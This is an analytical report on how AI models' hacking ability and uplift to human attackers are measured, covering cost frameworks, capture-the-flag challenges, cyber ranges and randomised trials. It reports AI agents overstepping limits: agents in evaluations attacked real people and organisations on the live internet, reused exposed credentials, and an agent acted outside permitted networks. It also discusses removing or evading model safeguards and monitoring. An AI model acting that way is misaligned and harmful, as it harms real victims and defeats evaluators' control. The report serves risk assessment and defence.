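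It is hard to translate a model's test score into a saving for the attacker. A model that solves 40% of the challenges for some skill doesn't make the corresponding stage of an attack 40% cheaper. One success in ten may be enough to replace an expert if attempts cost almost nothing and the attacker can easily tell which one worked, but even nine in ten may not be enough if a failed attempt alerts the victim. The saving also depends on how much of the real work the challenges represent and how much time people spend checking the model's output.

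Google DeepMind extended this approach in November 2025 for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. Its researchers again had experts estimate the cost of each phase of at least ten major attacks. This time they also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, one of the quantities missing from the earlier work. They used the estimates to interpret their test results, but the report's account of the cyber tests gives no figure for the resulting saving.

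Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models and at most one for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, although the experts who examined them thought it could probably have solved both properly. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded, so the score doesn't measure how reliably the model solved the challenges.

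Gemini 3 Pro completed none of a new set of 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. A model could therefore be good at nearly every difficult step that Google DeepMind tested separately and still be unable to combine them. Google DeepMind has released much newer models in the year since, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still includes cybersecurity among the risks assessed.

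### Why removing one bottleneck may change little

Even a reliable estimate of the cost saving wouldn't show how many more attacks to expect. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind every week. Something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000, and AI will make a large difference only if it affects that limit. This is the starting point of the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses*, part of a draft report written with the security specialist Carey Nachenberg and a panel of experts.

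The institute distinguishes two kinds of limit. At a "rate-limiting step", each additional attack becomes much harder than the last, for example because the attacker is running out of suitable victims. A "thermostatic effect" is a reaction to the attacks themselves, such as better defences or arrests. The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks if three conditions hold:

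1. It helps with all the rate-limiting steps.
2. No important thermostatic effect is holding attacks back.
3. It doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

The expert survey shows why the first condition matters. The 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks in total, or two to three each. Suppose the costs of a single attack were divided among its steps according to the survey's averages. If AI did all the weaponization for free, the attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 56% more attacks. If AI also did the reconnaissance for free, the budget would pay for more than twice as many attacks. By contrast, free installation would add only about 3%.

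Even a 56% increase depends on the attacker finding enough victims. In the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, one panellist says that when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware groups all use it immediately, but within a couple of weeks they run out of vulnerable organisations to attack and attacks fall again. Making the exploit even cheaper wouldn't create more victims, although a steady supply of new exploits would.

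Attackers may also be limited by something other than cost. Another panellist says that state groups can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, but usually lack intelligence about the target. They may also hold back because an attack would reveal their methods or invite retaliation. Criminals show some restraint too. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. But AI could give serious capabilities to people who care less about the consequences, and past restraint would then be a poor guide to future attacks.

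### Floods of traffic and targeted phishing

The Golden Gate Institute for AI has applied its method to two kinds of attack so far. In the simplest denial-of-service attacks, hijacked computers flood a victim's network with generic traffic. The institute expects AI to increase these only slightly, because they are limited by the number of easily hijacked computers and the number of profitable, unprotected victims, and AI won't do much to raise either. Other denial-of-service attacks imitate real visitors to a website, for instance by filling in forms. The institute expects these to increase because attackers have to tailor them to each site, and AI can do that work in bulk.

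Targeted phishing has more bottlenecks. Attackers have to find suitable people and persuade them, and to get deep into a company they also have to move between machines, gain higher permissions and recognise valuable data. An AI that writes better emails helps only with the persuasion. But a scammer who just wants the victim to send money can skip the later steps. The institute therefore expected AI agents to increase scams aimed at large numbers of people, especially those that require a conversation, well before they increased break-ins across whole company networks.

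These forecasts are informed judgements, not based on the kind of data that Rodriguez and colleagues collected. They also start from GPT-4 and treat capable agents as a later development, so some of the changes they predict have already happened. The Golden Gate Institute for AI calls its whole report, *AI and Cybersecurity*, an early, partial draft and says it is still deciding whether to continue. Three of the five planned attack analyses, including the one on critical infrastructure, are marked as unpublished.

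Attacks can also increase without all three conditions being met. Helping with one of three expensive steps still saves money, and that saving will be enough for some attackers. Attackers may also avoid a remaining bottleneck by changing methods, such as buying a stolen password when they can't write an exploit. Thermostatic effects take time, so if victims improve their defences only after a wave of attacks, the improvements come too late to prevent the damage from that wave.

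### What defenders gain

The third condition, that defenders gain less than attackers, may hold for some organisations and not for others. A software company can get a head start by using AI to find flaws before it releases a program, but its customers still have the slower job of installing fixes safely. The Golden Gate Institute for AI points out that attackers can try unreliable tools and discard the ones that fail, while a defender's mistake can shut down the business they are supposed to protect. The fastest attackers can also target organisations that are slow to defend themselves.

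Finding more flaws doesn't help a defender who can't deal with them. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) raises this problem for critical infrastructure, where AI may produce more vulnerability reports and alerts than staff can handle. It proposes judging decoys and other forms of deception by how much they cost the attacker relative to what the defender spends, as well as by how many attacks they detect. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly suggest using their framework to measure how much cost a defence adds back to each stage of an attack. A defence that makes an AI-assisted attacker spend another week on reconnaissance could cancel out some of the time the model saved, even if it never detects an attack.

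The Golden Gate Institute for AI praises the DeepMind work as far more detailed than its own, but criticises it for not considering how attackers and defenders will respond to each other. It also notes that the framework leaves out skills such as money laundering. This is a serious omission for financial crime, because a gang that can break into twice as many companies but launder no more money than before gains much less than its technical costs would suggest.

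### Adding the steps back together

Others have taken up the idea of looking for bottlenecks. Bengio and colleagues adapted the DeepMind diagram of the attack chain, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in its guidance that companies look for bottlenecks where AI could help attackers. But the analysis is still at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists it among the foundations that researchers need to build, along with a shared dataset tracing how particular capabilities led to harm in past operations.

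Estimating the chance that a whole attack succeeds from the chances for its separate steps is an unsolved problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance that an attacker with AI completes the same kind of attack. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%, while a test in which a model attempted the whole attack on a simulated network gives 60%. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy and uses the higher figure in its main calculations.

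The stage estimates may be too low, particularly if they reflect weaker models. The simulated network may also be easier than a real one. Or a model that fails at one stage may be able to go back and try another route, whereas multiplying the estimates treats any single failure as the end of the attack. The explanation matters to anyone using bottlenecks to judge risk, because a model that looks stuck at one stage might find a way around it.

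## What can tests of a model show about real attacks?

A model's estimated chance of completing an attack can vary widely depending on whether researchers test each stage separately or let the model attack a whole simulated network. These are two of the four main kinds of capability evaluation, listed here from least to most realistic.

| Kind of test | What the model does | What it informs in a threat model | What it leaves out |
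|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answers questions about security | Whether the model could advise an attacker | Carrying out the advice |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Breaks into a small prepared system | Skill at one stage of the attack chain | Joining the stages together |
| Benchmarks of real flaws | Finds, exploits or fixes flaws in real software | The cost of getting a working exploit | Everything the attacker does once inside |
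| Cyber ranges | Attacks a simulated network from start to finish | The chance that an attempt succeeds against one type of target | Real users and, usually, defenders who respond |

Murray and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying factors together, and these tests mostly help estimate one of them, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If researchers also publish the cost of each run, readers can estimate how many attempts an attacker could afford.

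### Questions, puzzles and real flaws

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models before and after release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat window, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and later moved to capture-the-flag challenges and then to cyber ranges. Knowledge questions made more sense when models could do little besides talk. A good score on such questions matters most if the attacker has time and some skill but lacks a particular piece of information. It matters less if the attacker can't follow the advice, or has a capable agent and so may not need it.

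Capture-the-flag challenges require the model to perform hacking tasks. One of the best-known collections is Cybench, which a team led by Stanford researchers published in 2024. Its 40 challenges come from four competitions for skilled hackers. Each is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. In the original tests without hints, the best model solved 17.5% of the challenges, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. By early 2026, the strongest models were solving nearly all of them.

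Scores on AISI's own challenges have risen in the same way. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

The designer of a challenge guarantees that there is a way in, and finding the hidden text confirms that the model has succeeded. A real attacker may spend days on a system that has no useful flaw. Challenges also test skills separately, so a model can do well on them, as Gemini 3 Pro did, and still fail to complete a whole attack.

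BountyBench, published in 2025 by some of the same researchers, uses real software instead. It covers 25 systems and 40 "bug bounties", rewards that organisations pay people for reporting flaws. These ranged from $10 to $30,485. An agent has to find a flaw without knowing where it is, exploit one that the researchers describe to it, or fix one. In the original tests, the best agents fixed 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5%, but found at most 12.5%.

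Whether a model can find flaws or only exploit them affects which attackers it helps. A criminal who attacks companies that haven't installed the latest fixes can start from a published description of the flaw, so they only need help exploiting it. A group that wants a zero-day has to find the flaw first. On the 2025 scores, AI would have helped the criminal much more than the group. But those scores are far out of date, and the thousands of flaws that Mythos found suggest that models have since become much better at finding them.

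A benchmark of this kind is relevant to weaponization, the stage that experts surveyed by Google DeepMind most consistently rated as expensive. It doesn't show whether an attacker with a working exploit could get from the first machine to anything valuable.

### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges are meant to show what a model could do in a real attack. AISI built one, called The Last Ones, to simulate an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps in nine groups, including reconnaissance, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs. The model has a standard set of security tools and reads the result of each action before choosing the next.

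In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These averages show partial progress that a pass rate would miss, but they are hard to convert into risk. An attacker who gets two-thirds of the way to a database may have none of its data, though any passwords stolen along the way may still be useful.

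How far a model gets also depends on how long it can keep working. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Older models gained much less from a larger allowance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows GPT-4o's progress leveling off early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber improve steeply beyond a million tokens. Testers who stop too soon will therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones.

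Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment, such as that in power stations and factories.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had done so before.

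AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. It couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The test, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also deliberately included a route for the attack.

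### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has stronger controls than The Last Ones, and this time AISI left no deliberate way through, so the model had to find one that the builders didn't know about.

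AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Constantin gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost of a solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The figures that made the headlines come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run alone, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI had spent building the range, but the five months are not an estimate of how long a human attacker would need. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares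 building a test with passing it.

How the two Astra models got in may matter more than how long they took. AISI says they did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. They also could not have read a published solution to Zero Energy, because nobody knew of one. Both points weaken a standard objection to hacking tests, that a model may only be repeating attacks it has read about.

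Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a lucky run. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were 78%, it would still solve all twelve about one time in twenty. The larger uncertainty is that every run attacked the same network. The runs show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not what share of real companies with similar defences it could break into, because a mistake by the builders of this network would help the model in every run.

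AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different instructions. The results also don't show that OpenAI is ahead of its competitors, because AISI hasn't yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. AISI considers the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results. Even so, two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

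### Safeguards off, nobody watching and a foothold inside

AISI switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking. A capability evaluation needs this, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the model refused. But the result then applies to an attacker who can use the model without those safeguards. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and Thesis9 reports that only approved security users get a more permissive version, which OpenAI still monitors.

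The result therefore applies to an attacker who has GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. That could be a thief who has copied the model, or an approved user who abuses the permissive version and evades the monitoring. An ordinary criminal with a subscription would have to get past the safeguards first, and AISI's runs don't measure how hard that is. For a model that anyone can download and modify, a test without safeguards is much closer to the conditions of a real attack, because the attacker can remove the safeguards.

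Zero Energy also had no security team to watch for suspicious activity and respond to it, only automated controls. AISI says its results therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to cut off the machine the model was using.

The runs also can't show that the model would fail against an organisation with a good security team. Setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model had little reason to avoid it. It might have behaved more carefully, and more slowly, if stealth had been part of the task. The absence of defenders is realistic for a small company whose only IT employee works only office hours, and such a company usually also has weaker controls than Zero Energy.

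AISI didn't intend the third condition. A configuration mistake gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold in the network. In MITRE ATT&CK's terms, the runs are good evidence about tactics such as Discovery and Lateral Movement, but much weaker evidence about Initial Access.

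How much the mistake matters depends on the threat model. It made the test more realistic for attackers who already have access to the network, such as a disgruntled employee or a criminal who has tricked an employee into opening a malicious file. But for an attacker who has only the company's web address, it removed what may be the hardest part, breaking in. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately, so that AISI can distinguish a model's ability to break in from its ability to move around the network afterwards.

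### Which attackers and which victims?

These conditions describe a fairly specific case. The attacker has an advanced model without safeguards and some way into the network. The victim is a company with a small on-premises network and good automated defences that nobody monitors. Unlike most companies, Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users. The model therefore has fewer routes to try, since it can't trick anybody, but also less to search through.

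The result applies better to some motives than to others. A company with valuable research is a natural target for spies, who usually want to stay unnoticed for as long as possible, and the test didn't measure whether the model could do that. A ransomware group needs to stay hidden only until it has copied and encrypted the files. A model that is fast but easy to detect may therefore be good enough for a ransomware group long before it is good enough for a spy. The group would still have to copy and encrypt a lot of data without being stopped, negotiate with the victim and launder the payment.

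The Last Ones remains the more relevant test for weakly defended companies, and solving Zero Energy makes success against them more plausible. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards. But it warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

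The evidence is weaker for power stations and factories. Cooling Tower is the only one of these ranges that includes industrial equipment, and the three completions in May were on a simulation that dates from before AISI began building hardened networks.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much and probably more. This is true of the models' ability in the environment AISI tested, but real attacks could succeed less often than AISI measured if a defender responds or a safeguard works.

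### What the cost of a run adds

Both Astra models solved every run they finished, so their success rates are the same, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as the other model and cost about 60% less. Time and cost can still show improvement after models solve a range every time and the success rate can't rise any further.

The cost of running a model can also be compared with an attacker's resources. RAND's scale allows $1,000 for an operation at OC1, its lowest level. That would pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at its median cost of $168, or two runs of GPT-6 Astra at its own median. Google DeepMind assumed a salary for its experts that comes to about $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, $168 would buy 40 minutes of an expert's work, and the 20 hours that a person would need for The Last Ones would cost $5,000.

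This doesn't show that Zero Energy lifts an amateur to a higher level. The $168 covers use of the model, but not getting hold of a version without safeguards, setting up the software around it, gaining the foothold or turning the stolen data into money. AISI's specialists also prepared the runs, and an amateur might have set them up badly.

An unreliable model can still be useful if each attempt is cheap. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, as Mythos Preview had on The Last Ones in April, an attacker would need a little over three attempts on average for each success. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The expected cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works:

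expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that succeeds 30% of the time at $50 an attempt costs about $167 per success, almost the same as a model that always succeeds at $168 an attempt. A table of success rates would make the second model look more than three times as dangerous. But comparing the models by cost per success assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If the first failure alerts the victim, the reliable model is much more useful against that victim. The two models are about equally useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company pays and can move on to another after a failure.

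The same formula gives some idea of how much it matters that real networks are harder to attack than simulated ones. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred succeeded, instead of every one, and that each attempt still cost $168. Each success would then cost $16,800 in use of the model, and a gang that expected a ransom of $50,000 would still have a reason to attack. So the defenders missing from the simulation could cut the success rate a hundredfold without making such attacks unprofitable, as long as the gang had enough footholds and the failed attempts didn't lead to arrests.

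KBY Technologies similarly concludes from the $168 figure that price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker and that the number of openings a company leaves will matter more. That seems right about the price of running the model, but cost is not the only limit in some threat models. Cheap runs would do little for attackers who lack access to the model, but would greatly help those who already have more stolen passwords than they can exploit.

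A fall in the time per run could hurt defenders even if the cost stayed the same, because they would have less time to notice an attack. At 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median attack would last nearly two days, so a company that checked its alerts every morning would have at least one chance to notice it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack could start in the evening and finish before lunch the next day, and its fastest could be over by midnight. An attacker can pay to run many attacks at once, but that doesn't make any one of them shorter.

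### Testing without the internet

Neither Astra model had internet access during the Zero Energy runs. In some tests, AISI used to disable some safety filters and allow internet access, because a real attacker would have it. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed a week later that agents had been attacking real people and organisations.

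AISI ran a single security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

As in AISI's incident, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

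By October, AISI had made the three changes it considered necessary before resuming. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs the tests and their surroundings. Restricting internet access reduces realism more than monitoring, which should have little effect because it lets staff stop a run that goes wrong without changing what the model can do before then.

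Real attackers use the internet throughout an attack to look up how unfamiliar products work, download tools, and research the company and its staff. A model without internet access can't do most of the reconnaissance and has to build any tool it lacks. Turning off the internet therefore tends to make a test harder than the corresponding part of a real attack, so a success is more impressive and a failure less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, might have done better with internet access.

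Turning off internet access also makes the test more accurate. A model with access can search for a published solution or attack something outside the test that happens to hold the answer, and testers may then mistake a shortcut for skill. Without access, they can be more confident that the model achieved its results inside the network they built.

Whether a test should give the model internet access depends on the threat model. Isolation takes relatively little away from a test of an insider moving through an office network, but it removes the search for a target from a test of a criminal looking for any company with weak security. In most of the summer's incidents, the models reached real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An isolated test range contains an exposed password only if its builders put one there, and they can't know how often a model would find one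 on the real internet.

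## How much does AI help a human attacker?

An uplift study tests people, unlike the Zero Energy runs, which tested models working alone. Researchers recruit people of known skill and randomly assign them to work with AI or with ordinary tools. Everyone attempts the same task, and researchers compare how many stages each group completes and how long it takes. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better hackers, or more eager to learn, than people who don't.

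Few published studies have done this for hacking. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials). Six of the studies were mainly about biology, and the rest covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and other subjects. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16, for commercial or security reasons, so there may be cyber trials that outsiders don't know about. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a tally covering seven AI developers, lists only one trial, by Anthropic, on biological weapons. It lists none for Meta, so it evidently omits the hacking study Meta published in 2024.

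### Compared with what?

Attackers already have search engines, published exploits, ready-made attack tools and older AI models. If the comparison group can't use these, researchers will credit the new model with help that attackers could have got elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow the comparison group only basic internet searches, while others provide human experts or alternative software.

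| What the comparison group has | What the difference between the groups measures |
|---|---|
| Search engines and existing attack tools | The effect of having AI at all |
| The same, plus an older or downloadable model | What the new model adds |
| The new model with its safeguards on, while the other group has it with them off | How much the safeguards hold people back |

Suppose 20% of novices complete an attack with ordinary tools, 45% with a model that anyone can download, and 50% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over ordinary tools but only 5 points over the downloadable model. A government planning its defences needs to know the 30-point figure, while the 5-point figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to release the new model.

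Comparing each model only with its nearest alternative can hide a large cumulative change. If six models in a row each add 5 percentage points to the success rate, no single release looks alarming, but the rate has risen by 30 points. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Keeping a comparison group away from AI is also hard. People in a drug trial who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the uplift looks smaller than it is. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, monitor what people do, or offer an amnesty afterwards and exclude the data of anyone who admits to cheating. Paying people for success makes them try harder, as a criminal would, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

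### Meta's study of Llama 3

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped people hack. They recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and a Llama 3 chatbot. The attack had four phases: scanning the machine, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining administrator rights.

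The non-experts completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. Those who completed the same phase in both hours were about nine minutes faster with the model on average. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes per phase. No non-expert gained administrator rights in either hour.

None of these differences in completion was statistically significant. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the non-experts' about a third of the time (p = 0.34) and the experts' about three-quarters of the time (p = 0.75). Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. They also acknowledged that results varied so much between participants that the study could detect only large effects.

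A more basic weakness in the design was that everybody used the model in the second hour, although Wan and colleagues randomised which machine people attacked first. The non-experts may have improved because they had just had an hour's practice. Other factors may have made the model seem less helpful than it was. Some sessions could have overrun into people's meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they thought the observers wanted to see them.

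After the test, 22 of the 31 non-experts said the model had helped them learn faster. But how helpful people found it had almost no correlation with how much time they had saved, so an attacker's enthusiasm for an AI tool is weak evidence that the tool works.

Llama 3 405B is now of historical interest only, and participants had to copy text between the chatbot and the hacking tools by hand.

### A larger trial with chatbots

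AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial with less skilled attackers in mind, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants chatbot access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The participants ranged from novices to technical people with some background in cybersecurity, and had eight hours to work on three complete attack chains.

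Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The estimated effects of AI on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

That doesn't show that AI failed to help. Suppose that in a trial, 8 of 40 novices succeeded without AI and 15 of 40 succeeded with it. The difference would be about 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +37. Those results would be consistent with AI making no difference and with AI nearly tripling the success rate.

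The effect of an 18-point rise depends on the starting percentage. In Murray and colleagues' formula, if nothing else changed, a rise from 2% to 20% would multiply the expected harm by ten, while a rise from 40% to 58% would increase it by 45%.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. The motivation may matter more to a volunteer who would otherwise have given up than to a criminal who expects to be paid.

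Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only people who finished may understate the time saved. If AI helps some weaker hackers finish, their slow times raise the AI group's average, while similar people without AI fail and aren't counted.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial may therefore understate how much the same models would help without safeguards.

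### A trial with an agent

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from a smaller trial in China. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by experience in penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, got Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. The other could use the same attack machine but no language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a simulated network, which had a section open to the outside and internal sections behind it.

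Experts scored each valid finding from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine or the equivalent. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once by itself.

| Result | 20 people with the agent | 20 people without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
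| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted networks | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both more findings and a higher score, which would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001). The difference in reaching internal machines, 13 against 3, is also convincing. By a simple test that ignores the pairing, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. The AI cost about 5% of the roughly $150 each participant earned.

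The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, and the group without AI found 11 high-severity or critical weaknesses that nobody in the group with AI found.

Several things could explain why Yu and colleagues found a clear effect when Aguirre and colleagues didn't. Yu's participants had a newer model and an agent that ran commands itself, whereas RAND's volunteers had to carry out a chatbot's advice. Yu and colleagues also counted every weakness that people found, and a small improvement is easier to detect in that count than in the number of people who complete a whole attack.

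### Do beginners or experts gain more?

The evidence on who benefits most is inconsistent. The Meta and RAND trials both hint that beginners gain more from chatbots, but neither establishes it. A hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not suggests the opposite for agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams had sizeable productivity gains with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned agents, so those that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

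One possible explanation is that a chatbot mainly supplies knowledge, which beginners lack, while an agent mainly supplies labour, which somebody has to direct. Skill with AI may matter as much as skill in hacking. In the contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate hacking skills who were new to AI solved few challenges.

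People's skill with AI also changes quickly. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI might show little uplift, yet succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. A trial with newcomers may therefore poorly predict how much the model will help attackers a year after its release.

### What volunteers can't show

Researchers can't recruit the attackers they are worried about, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers. Volunteers lose little if they fail, so they may give up sooner than a criminal, who may keep trying for weeks, buy help from somebody else or look for an easier victim. Prizes can make volunteers more persistent, but trials can't easily reproduce the fear of arrest or the ability to choose among thousands of targets.

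Even a large trial covers only a few kinds of attack, so AI that doesn't help people with the tested attack might still help them a great deal with another. In Paskov and colleagues' interviews, a researcher working on a cyber study questioned whether the laboratory tasks were realistic enough for the uplift to mean anything.

The people tested may also have the wrong level of skill for the decision the test is meant to inform. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the capability thresholds that AI companies had set. One of Microsoft's thresholds is about attackers with low to medium skill, and Amazon's is about someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. The threshold from Magic, another AI developer, includes the cost to an expert of finding zero-days. RAND's trial is relevant to Microsoft's threshold but much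 less so to Magic's. Meta tested experts, but on machines rated easy, which are probably not where an expert most needs help.

A model can also change during a study. The researcher working on the cyber study noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If that happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants use different versions of the model. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

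Using one model version throughout a trial doesn't stop newer models from appearing before the results are published. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the results came out on 28 May. By then, RAND's researchers had found that agents available in April could solve every challenge in the trial, a finding they published four weeks later. Repeating a trial means recruiting new people, whereas a benchmark can be rerun on a new model in days.

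### When the model does the hacking

When an agent can do nearly all the work, as Claude Code did in RAND's later test, a test of novices using it mostly measures whether they can install it, start it and let it run without interfering. RAND acknowledges that installing Claude Code may intimidate some people, but notes that a chatbot can help them do it.

Comparing people with and without AI doesn't show how well the model does alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biological tasks done on computers, uses a better design with four groups: novices without AI, novices with AI, models alone and human experts. Comparing assisted novices with the model alone shows whether the novices improve or worsen the model's results, and comparing assisted novices with experts shows how far AI can replace expertise.

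Yu and colleagues' results show why the extra comparison is useful. Their agent scored 76 alone, while people using it averaged 66, so by score the typical person added nothing. But 13 of the 20 people with an agent got into the internal network, and the agent alone did not. In a real attack, getting deeper into the network would often be worth more than finding another dozen weaknesses at its edge. This is weak evidence, though, because the agent ran alone only once and a second run might have gone differently.

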